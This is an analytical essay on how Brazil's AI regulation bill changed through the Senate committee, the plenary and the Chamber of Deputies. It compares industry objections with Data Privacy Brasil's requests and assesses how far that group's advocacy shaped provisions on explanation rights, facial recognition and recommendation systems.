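The public pressure had begun in May, when 24 business and professional bodies wrote to the committee about Gomes's preliminary text (Fórum Empresarial, *Marco Regulatório da IA*, 2024). They represented more than ten sectors, including software, start-ups, shopping centres and private universities. They welcomed the stronger role for sector regulators, self-regulation and regulatory sandboxes, and accepted that AI could worsen discrimination and concentrate power. But they asked for a longer consultation, because the bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70 and the committee hoped to vote within weeks. They also raised five objections.

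| Subject | The 24 bodies, May 2024 | Data Privacy Brasil, June speech and December note |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Make the SIA a body of equals and delete the authority's powers | Praised the SIA; no position on which regulator should prevail |
| Civil liability | Rely on existing laws | No position |
| New individual rights | Reconsider them, because they could cause mass litigation | Keep and develop non-discrimination; praised the principle that people can contest results |
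| New penalties | Avoid them, because regulators can already punish misconduct | No position |
| Governance duties | Let regulators set them according to context | Keep basic impact assessment duties during development |

By June, Gomes had dropped the special liability rules. In the Senate debate, Rony Vainzof, who had signed the letter as the forum's executive secretary, welcomed the change but still thought the text too prescriptive. He asked what existing law failed to cover. He said the LGPD already applied to discriminatory uses of personal data, and consumer law to a lack of transparency.

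This is a fair challenge for many commercial uses, but it fails against Data Privacy Brasil's main request in June. The LGPD largely exempts data processing done solely for public security, so it offers little help to someone a police camera has misidentified. The laws he named also don't provide the protection against automation that the Constitution leaves to legislation.

Vainzof had a stronger case against article 5, item III, which gave people a right to human participation in decisions by any AI system, whatever its risk. Gomes conceded in his report that AI could not always be limited to assisting human decision-makers. Vainzof wanted to delete the item, but a narrower solution would have been to restore the 2023 bill's threshold, which tied human review to a decision's effect on the person.

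He also warned about cost. A 2021 estimate put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at 31 billion euros and suggested that investment in AI could fall by almost 20%. That estimate predates the Act's final text by about three years and concerns a different law, so it is weak evidence of what the Brazilian bill would cost. Still, Data Privacy Brasil offered no figures of its own in response, though Zanatta supported lighter rules for new entrants.

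The main practical difference was over the regulator. The 24 bodies feared that a dominant authority would clash with existing agencies, and they noted that the ANPD could already act wherever AI used personal data. But Gomes's draft gave the coordinating authority full responsibility for sectors without their own regulator, which would include companies selling recruitment software. Deleting the authority's powers, as the 24 bodies proposed, would have left much of such a company's conduct unsupervised unless the SIA's members agreed on who should act.

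## Which of its points did the committee's text contain, and did they last?

The text the committee approved on 5 December 2024 contained most of what Bioni had defended almost fourteen months earlier, though often in a looser form. Data Privacy Brasil's 2024 requests were less successful. The senators adopted no moratorium on facial recognition and did not restore the protections workers had lost. The rapporteur removed recommendation systems from the high-risk list on 3 December, the same day the organisation asked the senators to keep them on it.

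### Four versions compared

In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) based his substitute on PL 2338/2023 because it was the most comprehensive of the ten bills before the committee and combined principles with practical rules. He listed 14 elements he had kept, including individual rights, impact assessments and regulation by risk. He presented a first version on 7 June, which the June column below follows, and a second on 18 June. He described the November version to the committee on 28 November and the final changes on 5 December, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) for those dates.

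| Subject | May 2023 bill | June 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of affected people | Arts. 5–12 | Arts. 5–11 | Art. 6 rights only for high-risk systems | Same | Already in 2023; weakened |
| Prohibited uses | Art. 14: three uses | Art. 13: adds autonomous weapons, crime prediction and child abuse material | Art. 13 | Art. 13: child abuse ban reworded | Already in 2023; strengthened |
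| High-risk list | Art. 17 | Art. 14: drops credit scoring and most biometric identification | Art. 14 | Art. 14: drops recommendation systems | Already in 2023; weakened |
| Revising categories with outside participation | Art. 18: consultation and hearing | Arts. 15–16: "social participation" | Large scale no longer a criterion | Information integrity no longer a criterion | Already in 2023; weakened |
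| Regulator's accountability | Arts. 32 and 35: annual reports, consultations, hearings | Arts. 44–45: annual reports, consultations | No change announced | Art. 16, §5, d: must justify new high-risk uses | Already in 2023; one duty added |
| Coordinating authority and sector regulators | Arts. 32–34 | Arts. 40–43: the SIA | ANPD coordinates | Art. 47: authority regulates directly only where no sector regulator exists | Already in 2023; strengthened |
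| Impact assessments | Arts. 22–26 | Arts. 25–31 | Preliminary assessment becomes voluntary | Art. 25: new limit on regulators' discretion | Already in 2023; weakened |
| Workers' protection | No separate section | Art. 55: guidelines | Most of the later art. 58 removed; training added | Human review rejected | Added in 2024; weakened |
| Facial recognition by police | Art. 15: needs a specific law and a court order | Art. 13, VII: four exceptions to a ban | No moratorium | No moratorium | Already in 2023; weakened |
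| Recommendation systems | Not listed | Art. 14, XIII: high risk | Art. 14, VIII: high risk | Off the list | Added in 2024; removed |

Some of the June changes settled matters that Bioni's speech had left open. Article 16 gave sector regulators precedence on technical questions in their own markets, and article 43 sent their disputes with the coordinating authority to a federal mediation chamber. Sector regulators could also list uses that were not high risk, so the high-risk list could shrink as well as grow. The same article exempted intermediate technologies that do not influence a decision. A tool that only sorted job applications by date of arrival would have been exempt.

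The version of 7 June left the choice of coordinating authority to the executive, as the 2023 bill had. According to DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2024), the version of 18 June named the ANPD. In November Gomes added that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to take on the work.

The November version weakened the basis for impact assessments by making the preliminary risk assessment voluntary. Under the June text, a company had to assess its system's risk, and a finding of high risk triggered the full impact assessment. Gomes argued that incentives would encourage companies to manage risks instead of merely complying. That may work for a bank with a compliance department, but a small firm that wrongly assumes its hiring tool is harmless would now have no duty to check. A regulator investigating later might find no document explaining the firm's reasoning.

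Non-discrimination, which Zanatta had asked senators to keep and develop, survived as article 5, item III, and still covered indirect bias, but its definition became narrower. In June, a neutral-looking criterion that put a group at a disadvantage counted as indirect discrimination unless it was not abusive and unlawful. By 3 December, it counted only if it was abusive or unlawful. An applicant whom a program ranked lower because of her postcode might then have to prove that using postcodes was illegitimate, whereas the June wording arguably left the company to defend it. The December definition also dropped the list of protected characteristics, such as race and gender, and referred only to personal characteristics.

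The drafts moved away from what Zanatta wanted on facial recognition. The 2023 bill allowed police to use continuous remote identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a court order. The June text banned real-time identification in public but let police use it for criminal investigations, searches for victims and missing people, crimes in progress, and recapturing fugitives or executing warrants. Only criminal investigations required a judge's prior authorisation. The text did require proportionality and human review of each match, and it made public bodies assess the impact of biometric systems before using them.

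Gomes also removed most biometric identification from the high-risk list, saying its widespread use had shown that it generally could not cause significant harm. That argument is reasonable for unlocking a phone but poor for police cameras, where a false match can put someone in jail. Shortly before the plenary vote, André Fernandes, who directs a technology law institute in Recife and belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that the text had made progress but still had gaps on facial recognition.

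The list of prohibited uses grew, though the last rewording may have narrowed one ban. The June text prohibited systems that "make possible" the production of child sexual abuse material, which the December text changed to systems with that purpose. A general image generator that users misuse would fit the June wording better.

### The right to explanation, from first draft to last

Article 8 of the 2023 bill gave this right to anyone an AI system affected and set a fifteen-day deadline.

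The June text moved the right to an explanation to article 6, item I, and limited it to systems that were high risk or produced relevant legal effects. It still required the company to explain how the system worked, what the decision's consequences would be, how much the system had contributed, which data and criteria it had used, how to contest the result, and what human supervision there was. It replaced the fifteen-day limit with a "reasonable" period and left the authority to set the deadlines.

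By 28 November, the right applied only to high-risk systems, and the text no longer listed the required contents. Companies had to provide "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information, with the details left to regulation. In *Complementação de Voto*, the version of 3 December, Gomes replaced "information" with "explanation" in article 7, which deals with deadlines. He announced no other change to the right between 28 November and the vote on 5 December.

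Under these changes, a rejected job applicant keeps her right because the list treats recruitment as high risk, but she must wait for a regulation to learn what the company must do and by when. A rejected loan applicant is worse off. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high risk, and Gomes wrote in June that it should stay there because it had undeniable consequences for people, but the list in his own draft omitted it. In June she could still have relied on the refusal's legal effects. By November she could not, and would have had to argue that credit was an essential service, a separate item on the list, or use other laws.

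The narrowing deals with Marcela Mattiuzzo's objection that the rights ignored a system's level of risk. A streaming service would no longer have to explain every film it suggested. But until December, recommendation systems designed to maximise engagement were on the high-risk list, so their users had the rights to an explanation, to contest a recommendation and to ask for human review. They lost these rights when Gomes took the systems off the list.

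### The last week before the committee vote

Gomes told the committee on 28 November that it had worked for 470 days, extended its term five times and received 149 amendments. Viana then allowed new amendments until 2 December, and senators submitted 49 more. In a note of 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil warned of three changes that it said industry wanted, and the committee decided all three that week.

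The copyright chapter survived with adjustments. Senator Marcos Rogério had proposed removing it, though he said he agreed with its aims and only wanted to put the rules in the copyright statute. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues read out the names of artists who supported the report for protecting their rights, including Gilberto Gil, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Data Privacy Brasil got the outcome it wanted on this point, as did these well-known artists.

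**Development and prototyping.** In June, Gomes exempted testing and research only if their purpose was exclusively scientific. The November text exempted research, testing and development until a system reached the market or entered service, except for tests in real conditions. A company could build a hiring tool before the AI law's duties applied, which is close to what the organisation opposed. The committee refused to widen the exemption further, and Gomes turned down an amendment because he considered the exemption broad enough. He accepted part of another amendment, which made a system's life cycle one of the limits on regulators' discretion over impact assessments.

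Gomes accepted amendments from Senators Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas, and part of one from Marcos Rogério, to remove recommendation systems from the high-risk list. He said the provision had proved too generic and could harm freedom of expression. In June he had listed them among the systems that needed greater care, because they could bias political debate and isolate people in groups that repeated the same ideas.

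Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed a narrower option, which was to treat large-scale content distribution as high risk where children could access the service or it affected their fundamental rights. Gomes rejected this because article 13 already protected minors by banning systems for child sexual abuse material. But that ban does not address the harm addictive apps do to children, which Bioni had raised in 2023.

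Gomes changed the text again on 5 December. He deleted risks to information integrity and the democratic process from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, along with article 31, which linked generative AI to information integrity. Two days earlier he had refused to delete those risks, noting that the UN, UNESCO and the G20 had all discussed the concept of information integrity.

Marcos Rogério objected that nobody could say who would decide what was reliable, and he feared a "ministry of truth". Senator Humberto Costa, who had spoken earlier in the meeting, considered the dispute artificial because the rule concerned the companies that produce AI, not people who share false information. He said that someone who asks an AI system for an article should be able to expect accurate information. Costa's distinction fits article 31, but it fits the criterion less well because the June draft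 had illustrated the criterion with the spread of disinformation.

On 5 December Gomes also accepted an amendment he had rejected on the 3rd, and it became article 77. As proposed, it allowed only specific legislation to regulate online content in ways that might affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to recommend content. Bioni had praised the bill for letting the regulator reclassify uses as circumstances changed. The committee kept that power in general, but if article 77 kept the amendment's proposed wording, the regulator probably could not use it to put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list.

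Costa and Carvalho each proposed guaranteeing human review when an automated decision punished or dismissed a worker. Costa mentioned app workers who lose their accounts without knowing why. Gomes rejected both amendments, saying that the section on workers offered minimum guarantees and only guided public policy, which the executive should develop. He also rejected Marcos Rogério's request to delete the section. Workers may have lost less than these rejections suggest, because article 6 gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, and the June list included decisions to end employment, an item to which Gomes announced no change.

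The committee approved the report without a recorded vote, in a meeting that lasted 78 minutes.

### Why a surviving provision proves little

Bioni helped write the 2023 draft, so a provision that survived from it does not show that his testimony changed anything. The right to explanation was in the text before he spoke and would probably have stayed there even if he had not testified. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), two directors of Data Privacy Brasil writing about the committee's approval, said the organisation took part in the drafting through Bioni's contributions to the commission of jurists. Those contributions date from 2022, so counting the same provisions as results of the 2023 hearing would credit the organisation twice for the same work.

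Better evidence would be a provision that was missing in 2023, that the organisation then requested and that later appeared in the text. Two provisions come close. The first is the duty in article 16 to justify new high-risk categories, which resembles Bioni's one suggestion for improving the bill, clearer accountability duties for the regulator. But Gomes attributed the change to an amendment by Mecias de Jesus, who wanted to limit regulators' discretion and give companies legal certainty. The amendment is compatible with Bioni's suggestion, but nothing connects the two.

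The other point is the ban on autonomous weapons, which the June text included a month after Coalizão Direitos na Rede's joint letter had raised the issue. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the text, but many groups backed the letter, so this is at best evidence of shared influence.

Gomes's reasons don't show whether Data Privacy Brasil influenced the text. His amendment analyses name senators and amendment numbers, and outside groups cannot table amendments, so an organisation's wording could reach the text through a senator without the analyses naming the organisation. In the last week, though, Gomes rejected the amendments closest to Data Privacy Brasil's positions on workers and recommendation systems.

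His acknowledgements add little evidence. In June he thanked about thirty organisations by name, including the coalition and the consumer group Idec, but not Data Privacy Brasil. On 28 November he thanked Bioni as one of the jurists. On 5 December he thanked the coalition again, along with the banking federation and the National Confederation of Industry. These lists are a poor measure of influence because they also include the ITI, whose representative had asked the committee to delete the articles on individual rights.

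Gomes said that the other bills had largely the same principles, such as transparency and freedom from discriminatory bias, and that his substitute included many of their proposals. A provision in the final text that matches the organisation's request could therefore have come from one of those bills instead.

### The Senate plenary

The full Senate approved the substitute on 10 December, with some adjustments. According to Senado Federal, senators submitted 45 further amendments. Of these, 14 were withdrawn by their author, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31.

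Randolfe Rodrigues had said in the committee that he wanted the plenary to reconsider the amendments on recommendation systems and freedom of expression, and Marcos Rogério had expected another debate on copyright. But senators withdrew every request for a separate vote, so the committee's late deletions stood unless the adjustments changed them. The general rights in article 5 also lasted. The version that Data Privacy Brasil quoted in September 2025 has the same three rights as Gomes's text of 3 December, including protection from indirect discrimination.

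### The Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In September, Data Privacy Brasil submitted proposals to the Chamber's special committee on AI. This time it quoted the current wording of provisions, explained what was wrong with them and supplied replacement text for parliamentary advisers to use, as Gomes had asked speakers to do in 2023.

Data Privacy Brasil's most important new request was a right to object to the use of personal data in building datasets and training AI. It said that X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun using their users' data by default after updating their terms, and that the ANPD's response had been insufficient. The LGPD already contains a right to object, but only to processing that breaks that law, and the proposed right has no such condition. Its weakness is that it does not say whether a company would have to leave someone's posts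 out of the next dataset, which is fairly easy, or remove their effect from a model it has already trained, which is much harder.

The organisation also wanted to limit the exemption for national defence by requiring defence systems to respect due process and the law's principles, following a similar rule in the LGPD. It asked for a definition of "vulnerable group", a term the bill uses often but does not define. With the IDP, a law school and research institute, it drafted rules on data governance and on sharing data between organisations. It also asked for mandatory labels on content modified by AI, audits aimed at disinformation, and digital literacy programmes. These measures would restore some of the attention to information integrity that the Senate had removed.

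It proposed making the procedure for impact assessments more detailed and ending sector regulators' power to set their own. This follows from Bioni's case for common minimum standards, but it conflicts with the Senate's decision to strengthen the sector regulators. They could reasonably answer that testing a diagnostic tool has little in common with testing a credit model.

Data Privacy Brasil returned to the division of powers in November. Its *Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025) considers how the coordinating authority can both act as a "residual regulator" where no sector regulator exists and set guidelines that every sector regulator must follow. Gomes had tried to clarify this on 5 December 2024 by rewriting article 47.

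It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted on the bill since then, or whether the bill had become law by December 2026. If the deputies amend it, the Senate will have to consider their changes.
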